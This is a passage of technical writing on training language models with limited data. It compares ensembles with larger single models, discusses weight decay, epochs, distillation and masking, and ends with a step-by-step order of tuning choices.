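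Kim and colleagues made a similar recommendation for training with weight decay. Members of a large ensemble worked best with twice the epochs and half the weight decay of the best single model. Each member overfits more than a model tuned for use on its own, but averaging removes enough of the damage to make this worthwhile. The rule held at every combination of model and corpus size they tried except the most over-parameterised one.

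### Several models or one larger model

Yang and colleagues compared four 85-million-parameter models, averaged as an ensemble, with one model twice as wide, which has as many parameters as the four together. After training on 100 million tokens, the ensemble's validation loss was lower by 0.16 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) Across six base model sizes, the advantage of ensembles over wider or deeper single models ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 nats.

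The comparison favours the ensemble in two ways. None of these models used weight decay, which large models need most. The comparison also counts 40 epochs of training for every run but keeps only the best checkpoint. By the fitted trends, the wide model reaches its minimum loss near epoch 6 and the ensemble near epoch 13, so more of the wide model's budget goes to epochs that don't improve its result.

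Kim and colleagues' results suggest that ensembles keep a smaller advantage over single models when both are properly regularised. An ensemble with 1.2 billion total parameters had a loss of 3.37, while their law for tuned single models gives 3.47 at that size. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated loss falls to 3.27 with unlimited members of that size, and to 3.17 if their size is also unlimited.

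Bordelon and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. In their random-feature model, a wider model beats an ensemble at equal compute. A wider model can express more of the target, which reduces the error that all ensemble members share, whereas ensembling does not reduce this error.

The amount of data explains much of the difference. The table gives test loss, as a percentage of the initial loss, for ensembles of 500-weight models and for single models of the same total size. The values come from the formulas for fully trained models in the section on late training, with a = 1.5, b = 1.25 and no label noise.

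| Total weights | Ensemble, unlimited data | Single model, unlimited data | Ensemble, P = 1,000 | Single model, P = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 1,000 | 7.4% | 6.6% | 12.4% | grows without limit |
| 2,000 | 6.5% | 4.7% | 9.3% | 11.5% |
| 10,000 | 5.8% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 5.7% |

With unlimited data, the single model always does better than the ensemble, and its advantage grows with the budget. With 1,000 examples, widening the model first takes it into the region around N = P, where it fits chance patterns most strongly, while the ensemble avoids that region. In simulations by Yang and colleagues that started from N = P/2, ensembles also did better than widening up to N = P at large budgets. Early stopping would improve the single model's worst results.

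In the last row, however, a very wide model wins even with limited data, because enough width averages out the same randomness that an ensemble does. Language models don't seem to behave this way, since Kim and colleagues estimate that a few small models beat a single model of any size. One possible reason is that separately trained networks can learn different features of the same data, whereas random features are fixed. Kim and colleagues point to theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which one network tends to learn only one of several useful features, and an ensemble learns more of them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the language-model results.

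Members can also be too small. For 150-million models, even the estimated limit of an infinite ensemble was worse than 3.43.

#### The cost of using an ensemble

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one of its members. Distillation reduces this by training a single "student" model on text that the ensemble generates, mixed with the original data. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, which had a loss of 3.32, into one student of the same size as each member. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained in the ordinary way, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

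Adding a second ensemble member lowers the loss more than masking does, for roughly the same training compute. The untuned ensemble of 300-million-parameter models had a loss limit of 3.34, so by the 1/M rule, two members should have a loss about 0.11 lower than one. Masking lowered the loss by 0.02 at a similar size, though on a different corpus. But masking adds no compute when the model is used, and the two methods can be combined.

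### An order of choices for a fixed corpus

1. **Tune weight decay and the number of epochs together.** For a language model with about one distinct token per parameter, a decay of 0.8 and 16 epochs is a reasonable start. Halve the decay when the corpus doubles. The decay is too strong if halving it lowers both the final training loss and the final validation loss. There are too many epochs if a complete run half as long ends with a lower validation loss.

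2. **Increase the model size, and retune both settings each time.** If a larger model does worse, raise its weight decay before concluding that it is too large. The size has gone far enough when a retuned model twice as large improves the loss by no more than the variation between seeds. For the 300-million models of Kim and colleagues, that variation had a standard deviation of 0.008.

3. **Add ensemble members.** Going from M to M + 1 members lowers the loss by V/(M(M + 1)), where V is the part that averaging can remove. With V = 0.23, as for the untuned 300-million models, the second member gains 0.11 and the fifth only 0.01. If the loss levels off at a disappointing value, the members are too small or the data is the limit, and more members won't help.

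4. **Train the members for longer, with less weight decay.** Four members can start from about 1.5 times the single-model epoch count, and a large ensemble from twice the epochs and half the decay. A rising validation loss in the individual members is not a reason to stop. Training has gone too far when the validation loss of their averaged prediction is higher than in a shorter complete run.

5. **Add masking, or distil the ensemble if it is too expensive to use.** Masking is too heavy if the validation loss on clean text rises. In distillation, the share of generated text is too large if reducing it lowers the student's loss on real held-out text.
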